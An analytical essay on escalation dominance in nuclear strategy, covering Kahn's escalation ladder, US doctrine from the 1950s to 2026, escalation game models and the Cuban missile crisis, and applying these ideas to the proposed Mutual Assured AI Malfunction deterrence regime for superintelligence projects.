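# Escalation dominance in nuclear strategy and in deterrence between AI powers

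## What escalation dominance means and how it entered American nuclear doctrine

The American strategist Herman Kahn introduced the term "escalation dominance" into Cold War nuclear strategy in the 1960s. A state has escalation dominance when it can gain by escalating a conflict (raising its intensity or widening its scope), or can defeat a rival's escalation, and the rival cannot do the same. The reasoning is that an opponent who expects to do worse at each higher level of violence has little reason to start a fight and good reason to settle one. The idea is well known, but it is hard to say whether American governments ever adopted it. Similar questions about threats and escalation arose again in 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rival states threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at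 nearly all cognitive tasks.

### The trouble with Berlin

Deterring a state means convincing it that acting will leave it worse off than holding back. A defender can threaten to inflict pain in return (deterrence by punishment) or to make the act fail (deterrence by denial). Either threat has to be credible, meaning the other side believes the defender would prefer to carry it out when the time came.

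For much of the 1950s, the United States relied on the threat of punishment. In January 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles threatened to retaliate "massively" against aggression, and people believed the threat at the time. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, a memorandum for the US Air Force, the strategist Bernard Brodie (1965) recalled that almost no one then doubted that a deliberate Soviet attack on Western Europe would bring an immediate American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

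That confidence ended as Soviet bombers and missiles came to threaten American cities. Both sides also learned to protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them or keeping them on the move. A state whose nuclear forces can survive an attack and still retaliate with devastating effect has a second-strike capability. When both sides have one, neither can win an all-out nuclear war, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

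MAD deters attacks on a country's own cities fairly well, but it works much less well for extended deterrence, which means deterring attacks on allies too. West Berlin was the hardest case because it lay deep inside East Germany and had only a small Western garrison. Moscow put pressure on the city in 1948, 1958 and 1961. If Soviet divisions had seized it, an American president who had promised all-out war would have had to break the promise or start an exchange that might kill tens of millions of Americans. Soviet leaders could work out that he would probably break the promise.

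Kahn saw this as early as *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage reprinted in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010). He considered what happens when a government uses the threat of general war to stop minor provocations. The threat is too dangerous for allies to live with if they find it credible, and the protection looks worthless if they don't. He proposed "safe-looking" limited-war forces for the small and medium cases.

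The allies had a similar complaint. Washington tried to reassure them by pointing to its growing stock of tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons in Europe. The French premier, Georges Pompidou, replied that using them would turn Europe into a scorched battleground and leave the United States untouched. Brodie thought it useless to keep insisting that Americans would accept national extermination for Europe's sake. He wrote that Washington could no longer effectively threaten general war as a first response to anything except a direct strategic attack on the United States, and that it should instead offer a serious local defense, with the possibility of escalation.

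### Kahn's ladder

Kahn explained at length what "worse to follow" could mean. He had trained as a physicist and worked on weapons design at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the Air Force. In 1960 he still wrote that escalation would probably run out of control. The Cuban missile crisis ended without a war in 1962, and by the time of *On Escalation* (1965), according to the British magazine Prospect, he had come to think governments could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least in its early stages.

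The book is built around an escalation ladder, an ordered list of increasingly severe actions open to the two sides. It has 44 rungs in seven groups. Four of them give the flavor:

- Rung 4, a confrontation of wills, in which each side hardens its position and tries to make backing down difficult for itself.
- Rung 9, dramatic military confrontations, the "eyeball to eyeball" test of nerve.
- Rung 12, large conventional war, with heavy casualties but no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
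- Rung 15, "Barely Nuclear War," in which a nuclear weapon goes off by accident, or one side uses one and tries to pass it off as an accident.

Most of the ladder is above that point. The historian Lawrence Freedman, whom Prospect interviewed, counts almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons from rung 15 upward. Even at rung 38, after a series of attacks on the enemy's weapons, Kahn hoped that both sides might spare the cities. All restraint disappears only at rung 44, "spasm" war. Echevarria (2021), in *Herman Kahn and Escalation*, interprets the ladder as an attempt to counter uncertainty by treating escalation as a bargaining process with steps along the way. Kahn protested that the ladder was a metaphor and a "scenario generator," and that no crisis had to follow any of its paths to the top.

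The most important gap between rungs is the nuclear threshold, which separates using no nuclear weapons from using any. Kahn thought that no other line was so clear or so easily understood once a war had begun, and he expected two or three uses to wear it away. Brodie objected that supporters of this "firebreak" were relying on the enemy to believe in it too, and he thought that using or threatening to use tactical nuclear weapons was at least as likely to check a war as to spread it. If the threshold is as fragile as Kahn feared, a government would be very reluctant to use an advantage on the rungs just above it.

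In a typical crisis, either side could win by increasing its effort, provided the other did not match the increase. Kahn (1970), in *The Concept of Escalation*, a reprinted extract, argues that each side is held back mostly by fear that the other will react or overreact, more than by the burden of the step itself. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, identify two kinds of strategy in Kahn's book: a state can exploit the features of the level at which it is already fighting, or it can exploit the danger that the fighting will get worse. Escalation dominance bears on both, since a side that is strong two rungs up the escalation ladder can threaten to go there. But exploiting danger also leads to what Kahn and Thomas Schelling called a competition in risk-taking, where the side less willing to bear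 the shared danger yields. Most of the objections to escalation dominance start from this competition.

### Kahn's two definitions and RAND's

In 1965 Kahn defined escalation dominance as a capacity that allows its possessor, other things being equal, "to enjoy marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder," as quoted in Prospect. This is a weaker condition than an advantage at every rung, which is how the term is often summarized. A region could be a handful of rungs, so a country could dominate the rungs around a naval blockade even if its army was hopelessly outnumbered on the rungs of a land war. "Marked advantages" may also fall well short of winning. And "other things being equal" sets aside any difference in how much the two sides care about the dispute, which in a real crisis may be the largest difference between them.

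Kahn set a much stricter standard for escalation dominance in *Thinking About the Unthinkable in the 1980s*, published posthumously in 1984. In the extract that Wohlstetter gives, he wrote that it requires Soviet leaders to "always consider conciliation to be preferable to continued conflict and escalation." This definition is no longer limited to a region of the escalation ladder. It also depends on what Soviet leaders would prefer rather than on what American forces can do, so counting missiles cannot establish whether the standard is met. Kahn concluded that meeting it called for much more military power than assured destruction did. He thought it was the necessary measure of how much was enough, because the United States had undertaken to defend Western Europe.

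RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan and four colleagues, has a definition that is easier to apply. One side has escalation dominance when it can hurt its opponent, or put it at a disadvantage, by escalating, and the opponent cannot answer in kind. The opponent may be unable to escalate at all, or it may be able to but would end up no better off. Morgan and his colleagues distinguish this from the ideal of being able to win at any level and choose the level, which they consider even less plausible. They add that dominance works as a threat only to the extent that the enemy recognizes it.

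RAND also doubts that states achieve escalation dominance very often. Even a much weaker enemy usually has some way to escalate, and high stakes combined with few options can push it into desperate measures, such as irregular warfare or using its own citizens as human shields. RAND therefore recommends treating dominance as an aspiration, not a feasible policy objective. It argues that an analyst must already know each side's options, and how each would fare if it used them, to judge whether a state has escalation dominance, and that the label then adds no information.

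### Three things it is easily confused with

Having more weapons does not guarantee escalation dominance. American forces can outgun almost any insurgent group at every level of violence, but RAND points out that insurgents often hold the escalatory advantage because Americans are averse to killing large numbers of civilians.

Escalation dominance is also different from a first-strike capability, the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before it can retaliate with them. Such a capability would help a state greatly in achieving dominance on the top rungs, but a state can also dominate a conflict in which that capability is irrelevant. Serbia had no nuclear forces when NATO bombed it in 1999 over Kosovo, but RAND judges that NATO gradually achieved something close to dominance. Serbian air defenses were largely ineffective, NATO's bombing errors did not weaken its resolve, and the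 outside help that Belgrade hoped for made no difference.

Control over escalation, the ability to keep a conflict at the level one wants, is also different from escalation dominance. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defense target for purely operational reasons. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this as a major escalation. Although NATO was much the stronger side, it had crossed a threshold it didn't know existed.

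### From flexible response to the 2026 guidance

The first official answer to the Berlin problem was flexible response, which the Kennedy administration took up in the early 1960s and NATO formally adopted in 1967. It meant meeting an attack at the attacker's level of force while keeping the option to escalate. Brodie wrote in 1965 that official American statements had for some time promised to resist local aggression locally, at least at first.

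Flexible response was largely a plan for what to do if NATO was losing, not a claim of dominance. Kevin Tebbit, later the top civil servant at the British Ministry of Defence, told Prospect that, as the British understood it, NATO would answer a conventional attack in kind but reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if Warsaw Pact forces were about to overrun its territory. The first use would signal that NATO was ready to go further, in order to persuade Moscow to stop. The British rejected the idea that anyone could win a nuclear war, and Tebbit and his colleagues mocked Kahn's ladder as "99 steps to Armageddon." They also had a practical reason for dismissing it, since Britain and France, unlike the United States, did not have the forces to work through those steps.

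Brodie's own position was closer to escalation dominance. He argued that the Soviets understood how badly they would fare at or beyond the lowest nuclear levels, and so "our increasing superiority as conflict escalates does and should matter." He thought superiority mattered mainly because it made one side more willing to escalate than the other, though he allowed that other influences affect willingness too. His argument relied on an American lead, which was temporary. Fitzsimmons (2017) writes in *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance* that as Soviet nuclear forces approached parity, American policymakers turned to "limited nuclear options," weapons and plans that might include using nuclear weapons first but aimed to end a war short of catastrophe.

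Richard Nixon made such options presidential policy in January 1974 with National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), a secret directive since declassified. Existing war plans consisted mostly of very large attacks. Nixon ordered planners to prepare a wide range of smaller ones, so that the United States could try to end a war early, on acceptable terms and at the lowest feasible level of conflict. They were also to spare some vital Soviet targets as hostages and give Soviet leaders time to reconsider. These measures were meant to control escalation, but they did not require the United States to come out ahead at each step.

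Jimmy Carter's Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), signed in July 1980, went further. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, called the policy a countervailing strategy. It aimed to ensure that any adversary considering aggression would see no plausible outcome it could regard as victory. To meet that standard, American forces had to be able to keep fighting and frustrate Soviet war aims at many levels of conflict. This is deterrence by denial, which differs from dominance because two rivals can achieve it against each other at the same time, while only one can be dominant.

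In practice, escalation dominance can be hard to distinguish from the strategy in Carter's directive. Also in 1980, the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne argued in "Victory Is Possible" that an adequate American posture would deny Moscow "any plausible hope of success at any level of strategic conflict." Fitzsimmons quotes this as an expression of escalation dominance, but the sentence would fit in Carter's directive too. Unlike the directive, Gray and Payne wanted the United States to plan to win, and for a while the Reagan administration talked in similar terms. The Pentagon's 1982 defense guidance, which leaked to the press, called for American forces to prevail in a nuclear war and make Moscow seek peace on terms favorable to the United States. Of the Cold War planning documents discussed here, this one probably comes closest to Kahn's 1984 standard.

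Fitzsimmons concludes that Washington never explicitly codified escalation dominance in its declaratory policy, meaning the policy it announced in public. The directives of 1974 and 1980 were secret, so his conclusion does not quite settle what presidents wanted, but the declassified texts support it.

The Soviet collapse then gave the United States much of the advantage its planners had tried and failed to secure. They became "accustomed to escalation dominance," in a phrase Fitzsimmons quotes from the defense analyst Elbridge Colby. The Air Force wrote the term into its doctrine. Its 2003 manual on strategic attack, which RAND cites, defines escalation dominance as the ability to increase the harm an enemy suffers for defiance while denying it any chance to neutralize that harm or escalate in return. The likely opponents at the time were regional powers far weaker than the Soviet Union.

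Since then the worry has been that Russia, China or North Korea might use one or two nuclear weapons to avoid losing a regional war. In 2015 the deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, told Congress that anyone who expected to control escalation through nuclear use was "literally playing with fire." In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration nonetheless added a low-yield warhead for submarine-launched missiles and began work on a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines. The stated purpose was to keep Russia from mistakenly believing that limited nuclear use would bring it an advantage, which is again deterrence by denial. In its 2022 review, the Biden administration kept the warhead and canceled the cruise missile.

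Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, is in charge of a new nuclear strategy that has been taking shape in 2026. DeCamp (2026), *Pentagon Drafting New Nuclear Strategy To Expand Options for Tactical Nuclear Weapons Use*, an article on the anti-war site Antiwar.com that relays reporting by NBC News, describes an August draft that would give the president more "options" built on tactical weapons. Two weeks later, the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control, ran the headline *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). More options on the lower nuclear rungs of the escalation ladder could fill the gap that a Russian or Chinese leader might hope to exploit, as the 2018 review intended, or they could begin an attempt to hold the advantage on those rungs. The reported aim of giving the president more options does not by itself commit the United States to seeking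 that advantage.

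## When an advantage on the ladder deters, and when it does not

Suppose a state does hold an advantage over some stretch of the escalation ladder. The argument that this will stop a rival from starting a fight has four premises:

1. The rungs are distinct, so a government can tell when either side has moved up one.
2. Both sides read the rungs alike.
3. The two sides can stop escalating, so a war can settle at one rung without sliding to the next.
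4. The side that would lose at the next rung yields at this one.

The rungs of an escalation ladder are less distinct than the image suggests, because thresholds exist in the minds of the people fighting. RAND points out that the great firebombing raid on Tokyo in 1945 did more damage than the atomic bomb at Hiroshima, yet American and Japanese leaders both saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war. Those leaders happened to agree, but two governments might well disagree about whether a nuclear burst in space crosses a threshold if it destroys satellites and kills nobody on the ground. RAND doubts that American leaders could say in advance how they would respond to an attack on their own satellites.

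RAND objects to the ladder metaphor because nobody can fall up a ladder, whereas states can escalate by accident. It instead compares escalation to crossing a steep mountainside with all-out war at the bottom. In 2004, escalation got out of control in a US Air Force war game, surprising both the players and the controllers. The Air Force commissioned RAND's study because of this and similar events in other large war games over the previous few years.

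The fourth premise concerns how a rational government would choose, so game theory can check it even if the other three hold.

### A game with two levels

The mathematician Marc Kilgour and the political scientist Frank Zagare built a suitable model, the Asymmetric Escalation Game. In the version that Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, describe, there are two levels of conflict, and both players know exactly when someone has crossed from the lower to the higher. The moves run as follows:

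- The Challenger either leaves the status quo alone or demands a change to it.
- If it makes a demand, the Defender can concede, respond in kind or escalate.
- If the Defender responds in kind, the Challenger can stop there, which leaves a limited conflict, or escalate. If it escalates, the Defender must either give in or fight an all-out conflict.
- If the Defender escalates straight away, the Challenger must either back down or fight an all-out conflict.

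Kilgour and Zagare assume that each side prefers winning to losing, and prefers to do either at the lowest possible level of violence. They leave open whether each side would rather fight than give way, because that preference determines whether its threats are credible. The payoffs below are invented to fit these assumptions, and only their order matters.

| Outcome | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
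| Status quo | 6 | 10 |
| Defender concedes | 10 | 4 |
| Limited conflict | 3 | 5 |
| Challenger wins by escalating | 5 | 2 |
| Defender wins by escalating | 0 | 8 |
| All-out conflict | 1 | 1 |

We can solve the game by working backward from the last decision. If the Challenger has escalated past a limited response, the Defender gets 2 by giving in and 1 by fighting, so it gives in. The Challenger can foresee this, so after a response in kind it expects 5 from escalating and 3 from stopping, and it escalates. If the Defender had escalated at once, the Challenger would have fought, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0, and the Defender would have received 1.

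After a demand, the Defender therefore gets 4 if it concedes, 2 if it responds in kind and 1 if it escalates, so it concedes. The Challenger makes the demand because it expects to get 10 instead of the 6 it has now.

This Defender would rather fight a limited conflict, which it values at 5, than concede, which it values at 4. It concedes anyway because the Challenger would not let the conflict stay limited. So far the fourth premise holds up well, because the Defender's weakness at the higher level keeps it from using its strength at the lower one.

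Swapping the Defender's last two values gives it 2 from all-out conflict and 1 from letting the Challenger win by escalating, so it would fight at the final decision. The Challenger then expects only 1 from escalating past a limited response, so it would stop at the limited conflict and take 3. The Defender would therefore respond in kind, which gives it 5. Because making a demand would get the Challenger 3 and it already has 6, it makes no demand.

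The only change is that the Defender would now rather fight at the higher level than be beaten there. It is still not superior at either level, all-out conflict is still a disaster for it, and the Challenger's payoffs are the same. A credible response at each level is enough to deter, which is closer to what Harold Brown asked of American forces in 1980 than to escalation dominance.

Kilgour and Zagare find that, when each side knows the other's preferences, the status quo holds if the Defender's threats are credible at both levels, or if the Challenger would back down rather than fight all-out, because then the Defender could escalate at once and win. A Defender that would fight all-out but not at the lower level still has to concede to a determined Challenger. The United States was in roughly this position over Berlin under massive retaliation.

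The Defender can deter without superiority, but its forces must be good enough to make a limited conflict worse for the Challenger than the status quo. If the Challenger valued limited conflict at 7 instead of 3, it would prefer that to the status quo and would start one even if it were sure the Defender would resist. Kilgour and Zagare give the example of Prussia's attack on Austria in 1866. Prussia had better rifles and made better use of its railways, and Austrian resistance was not painful enough to deter Bismarck. The prospect of French intervention helped to keep the war from widening.

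### Where dominance fits in the game

In their book *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) illustrate escalation dominance in this game with a set of assumptions about the players' preferences. As in Kahn's 1984 definition, dominance depends on what each side would choose to do. The payoffs in the table are a natural example because the Challenger would fight at the top of the ladder and the Defender would not.

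It also matters who has the advantage. The peace holds if only the Defender would fight at the highest level, but the Defender may have to give way if only the Challenger would. Zagare (1992), in *NATO, Rational Escalation and Flexible Response*, extended an earlier family of models to three levels and concluded that escalation dominance at any level is "usually destabilizing." Those models are built from games of mutual deterrence, in which either state may upset the status quo. This probably explains why one-sided strength looks more dangerous in them. American writers on escalation dominance have generally assumed that the United States would be the defender.

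These treatments are not widely known. During the war with Iran in 2026, commentators used the term so often that Omar AlUbaydli, research director of the Bahraini think tank Derasat, wrote *Why escalation dominance is not formal game theory but is still useful* for puzzled game theorists. He calls escalation dominance a heuristic with no agreed mathematical form. He is right that it has no standard definition, but it does appear in academic papers on game theory, which he denies.

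Players in the Asymmetric Escalation Game fight only when they lack full information. With full information, either the Challenger makes no demand or the Defender concedes at once. Kilgour and Zagare find that limited conflict is most likely when the Challenger expects no resistance, meets some, and stops because it concludes that a Defender willing to fight at the lower level would probably fight at the higher one too. They think France did this at Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898, as did the Soviet Union during the Berlin blockade of 1948.

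Austria-Hungary drew the opposite conclusion in July 1914. Russia's partial mobilization was a surprise, but Vienna took it for a bluff and pressed on against Serbia. The model allows for both reactions but doesn't predict which will occur, because for any given set of beliefs there are at least two consistent patterns of behavior and sometimes as many as six.

### Competition in risk-taking

In Kilgour and Zagare's game, all-out war happens only if someone chooses it. The economist Thomas Schelling thought nuclear threats work differently. Under MAD, a threat of deliberate all-out war is hard to believe, but a government can take a smaller step that might lead to catastrophe without anyone choosing it. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance." He compared it to two men fighting in a canoe. Either can rock the boat, both may drown, and the one who minds the rocking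 more has a reason to give in.

A simple calculation shows how this affects the fourth premise. Suppose yielding is worth 0, prevailing is worth W, and disaster is worth −D. If a state that stands firm faces disaster with probability p and prevails if disaster doesn't occur, the expected value of standing firm is (1 − p)W − pD. The state will accept any risk up to W/(W + D), which Daniel Ellsberg, then at RAND, called the critical risk.

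Suppose disaster would be a loss of 100 for each side, and the Defender values the disputed city at 25 while the Challenger values it at 10. The Defender will then tolerate a 20 percent risk of disaster, and the Challenger only about 9 percent. If the Defender can take a step with a 15 percent risk of disaster, the Challenger should back off even if its army would win the battle for the city, because battlefield strength is not part of this calculation.

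The political scientist Robert Jervis used this to attack American doctrine in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). He argued that under MAD, an advantage at some level of fighting is neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence. A state can still escalate to a rung where it would lose, because doing so raises the danger for both sides, and the same danger may hold back a state that would win there. Fitzsimmons, writing in War on the Rocks, lists at least five problems with escalation dominance and puts unequal stakes first, since a regional power fighting near its own borders may care more about the outcome than the United States does.

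Robert Powell, another political scientist, formalized Schelling's idea in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987). In his model, two states take turns choosing whether to submit, attack or escalate, and each escalation carries some risk of a war that neither controls. A crisis occurs only because each state is unsure how much risk the other will accept. If they knew, the less resolute state would give way at the start.

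Kilgour and Zagare say that the view of crises as competitions in risk-taking "lacks empirical support," and they point to how cautious American and Soviet leaders were in the worst moments of the Cold War. This is a fair point against the idea that presidents coolly adjust the odds of catastrophe. It is less damaging to Jervis, who would expect leaders to fear the shared risk.

### What superiority might still buy

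Defenders of superiority have a good reply that uses the same arithmetic. The risk a state will run depends on how much harm a disaster would do to it, and military forces can change that. Colin Gray and Keith Payne made a version of this argument in 1980. They thought an American president who could not protect the country would be too frightened to carry out his own threats. They also thought that enough weapons aimed at Soviet forces, plus civil defense and missile defense, might hold American deaths to about 20 million, which would make American threats more believable.

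The political scientist Matthew Kroenig later put the argument in Schelling's terms. In his view, the side with the larger arsenal can run more risk because a nuclear war, though terrible for both sides, would be somewhat less terrible for that side. It could destroy more of the enemy's weapons before they were used.

In the example above, suppose better forces cut the Challenger's loss from 100 to 50. It will now tolerate a risk of about 17 percent, which is still below the Defender's 20. Its loss has to fall below 40 before it will tolerate more risk than the Defender. Tolerance for risk depends on the ratio of stakes to losses, so a state whose stake is two and a half times smaller than its rival's must also expect to lose two and a half times less to match its rival's tolerance. That might be possible against a small or vulnerable arsenal. Against a rival that can destroy most of a country's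 cities even after being attacked, it is hard to see how a few hundred extra warheads could reduce that country's losses enough. Kroenig's mechanism is sound, but the size of its effect depends on how much damage superiority prevents.

Local strength may also help by shortening the war. In a 2025 model, *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, the danger of accidental nuclear war depends partly on how long the fighting lasts. For example, if each week of fighting carries a 2 percent risk, four weeks carry almost 8 percent, so a single, more violent week at 5 percent would be safer. The model implies that deterrence may need larger conventional forces when nuclear risk is considered, even though one might expect nuclear weapons to replace them. An advantage on the lower rungs would then be worth having even in a competition in risk-taking, if it were large enough to end the war quickly.

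### Two studies that disagree

In 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies of these questions in the same issue.

Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* covers 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. He counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, which gave him 52 observations. The state with more nuclear warheads achieved its basic goals 54 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the state with fewer. The relationship remained after he controlled for conventional military power and other differences.

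*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, examined more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change what it was doing, for instance by giving up territory. Threats from states with nuclear weapons worked about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for threats from states without them. Sechser and Fuhrmann concluded that nuclear weapons are poor tools for this kind of coercion because they are little use for seizing anything, and using them as punishment would do the attacker too much harm.

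The studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Kroenig counts a state as winning if it got what it wanted, which includes resisting another state's demand. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only attempts to make a target change course. Superiority could therefore help a state keep what it has but do little to help it take more. Kroenig also compares larger arsenals with smaller ones, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly compare having nuclear weapons with having none.

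I would not lean heavily on either result.

Kroenig's 52 observations come from only 20 crises, and in many of them the side with more warheads was the United States, which had other advantages too. The nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data may have threatened mainly stubborn opponents, since a target that gives way before it is threatened does not appear in the data. A warhead count is also a crude measure of escalation dominance.

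### Cuba, October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was far ahead on nearly every rung that mattered locally. When American aircraft found Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba, the US Navy controlled the surrounding sea and the Army could have invaded the island. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, later put the count of strategic warheads at about 5,000 for the United States and 300 for the Soviet Union. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on October 22, 1962, and within a week Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

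A believer in escalation dominance would see the Cuban missile crisis as close to a textbook success. Khrushchev could not break the blockade, defend Cuba or win a nuclear war. He told his colleagues on October 25 that if Soviet forces fired, the Americans would fire back, and he proposed to trade the missiles for an American promise not to invade. Kilgour and Zagare read the case similarly but emphasize surprise. Khrushchev had expected no forceful response, and the blockade persuaded him that Kennedy would go further if he had to.

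Kennedy's behavior is harder to explain by dominance. He rejected an air strike, partly because the Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, and a few surviving ones could have destroyed American cities. He also feared that Khrushchev would retaliate against Berlin, where the Soviet Union had the local advantage. To settle the crisis, he publicly pledged not to invade Cuba and privately assured the Soviets that American missiles would leave Turkey. A leader confident of winning at every level would have had little reason to make these concessions.

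The bargain also fits poorly with the risk-taking account, because Powell's model doesn't allow for compromise. A crisis in the model ends only when one side submits or both meet disaster. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Influence of Nuclear Weapons in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1985), found little sign in the records of White House meetings that anyone wanted to win by showing more resolve than the Soviets. But he thought that nuclear inferiority influenced Moscow. The evidence as a whole suggests that American superiority contributed more to Khrushchev's retreat than to any boldness on Kennedy's part.

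*We Haven't Got But One More Day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath 2019) argues that both sides in the Cuban missile crisis lost control over the risk. On October 27, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow. Soviet forces on the island also had dozens of tactical nuclear weapons that Washington did not know about. The American advantage looked greatest in an invasion, but an invasion could have started a nuclear war on the beaches.

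## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and its ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, carry the escalation ladder over from nuclear crises to the race for advanced AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. They describe a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Their argument has three steps:

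1. If one state alone builds superintelligence, every rival is in danger. A builder that keeps control of it may gain a strategic monopoly, meaning complete dominance, including the power to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. A builder that loses control of it may endanger everyone.
2. AI projects are easier to disable than to protect.
3. Rivals will therefore disable a project that threatens them, and a state that expects this has little reason to begin one.

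The danger to rivals depends on how far ahead the builder gets. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the gap between American and Chinese AI is what threatens China, so reaching superintelligence a week after America would not automatically ruin it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a large gap to open through an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors.

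Wildeford and Delaney doubted this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, published in April 2025. They wrote that China was then only about six months behind and could very likely steal American models if it wanted to. They also thought it could protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a second-strike capability. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered several critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that a recursion could turn a short lead into an enormous one. At ten times the usual pace of research, for example, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. This answers the point about China's lag but not the one about its nuclear forces, which might survive a rival's superintelligence even if China could not match it. Still, MAIM requires only that governments fear a strategic monopoly, which they could do even if none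 would ever have come about.

For the second step, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters whose size and heat make them hard to put underground. They add that most AI companies have lax security and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. These are features of how companies build AI now, and a determined government could change some of them.

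### The rungs and the rules

The example ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* has five kinds of action, in rising order of severity:

- Espionage against a rival's AI projects.
- Covert sabotage.
- Overt cyberattack.
- Physical attack on datacenters.
- Broader hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

An attack meant to disable an AI project by any of these means is a maiming attack. Most of Kahn's 44 rungs would fit inside the last category. The largest step is probably the one up to physical attack, because a missile strike on a datacenter in China or the United States is a strike on the territory of a nuclear power.

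Hendrycks and colleagues think states will drift into something like MAIM whether or not anyone plans it, and they propose measures to make it less dangerous. States should declare their ladders in advance, which would help a rival tell a limited act of sabotage from the start of a war. They should build datacenters in remote places, where an attack would kill few civilians. They should also use inspections, eventually with help from AI, to distinguish a dangerous project from a datacenter that only runs consumer chatbots.

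States should also avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation. This is an odd thing to ask of a government, since it means deliberately leaving its most valuable technology exposed. It is also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's aims, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because much of the security that would stop a criminal from stealing a model would also hinder a foreign intelligence service.

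### Vulnerability instead of superiority

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently, and both differ from escalation dominance.

| | MAD | Escalation dominance | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state needs | Nuclear forces that survive a first strike | Better options than its rival has at higher rungs | The means to disable its rival's AI project |
| Can both sides have it? | Yes | No | Yes |
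| When the state would act | After an attack | When a rival starts or widens a fight | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What it mainly threatens | Punishment | A worse outcome at each higher level | Failure of the project (denial) |

The difference in timing follows from what superintelligence might do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), first considers a nuclear standoff for comparison. A first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize V. Otherwise it brings damage D, and the attacker loses I in both cases. If waiting brings neither gain nor loss, striking is better than waiting only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I at 0 and D at 100, a strike that works half the time needs a prize above 100, and one that works a tenth of the time needs a prize above 900. A first strike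 against a secure arsenal is therefore a very bad bet, because it is unlikely to succeed.

Under the model's assumptions, the loser of an AI race has no such protection. If the leader controls its AGI, it dominates the follower in every domain, and if it fails to control it, both are ruined. A rival that wants to prevent either outcome therefore has to act beforehand.

Hendrycks and Khoja use this difference to answer Wildeford and Delaney, who listed seven conditions that make MAD work and found each missing or doubtful in MAIM. In a nuclear attack, for instance, the victim can see the missiles coming, knows who sent them and can be confident of hitting back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. A state disrupts a project because the project is dangerous, much as the United States has tried to disrupt Iran's nuclear program, and the prospect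 of sabotage can deter regardless of who carries it out.

The reply succeeds on retaliation, although Hendrycks and colleagues had invited the misunderstanding by writing of a "retaliatory response" in their original conclusion. It succeeds only partly on attribution. A builder that expects its project to fail doesn't need to know who will sabotage it. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want the lower rungs to communicate a rival's growing discomfort, and an unexplained fault communicates very little, because the builder might blame bad engineering or the wrong country.

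In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires that both can. If both sides' nuclear arsenals were vulnerable, each would have a strong reason to strike first. That incentive is somewhat weaker with AI projects, at least until one of them produces something that can stop the sabotage, because wrecking a rival's project does not usually destroy its ability to wreck yours.

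*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the terms "subnuclear dominance" and "strategic monopoly" for advantages that superintelligence might bring, but it does not use "escalation dominance." Under Kahn's 1965 definition of that term, subnuclear dominance would be an advantage over the part of the ladder below the nuclear threshold, and a strategic monopoly would be an advantage over all of it. MAIM is thus meant to stop anyone from gaining roughly what Kahn called escalation dominance. The regime itself does not require superiority, so a state with fewer chips and a weaker army could take part, provided it could disable the stronger state's AI projects.

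### How superiority comes back in

That provision covers less than it seems to, because the stronger state may not tolerate sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM's biggest credibility problem is that a state can deter maiming attacks by threatening to escalate in response. Under their reading of the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

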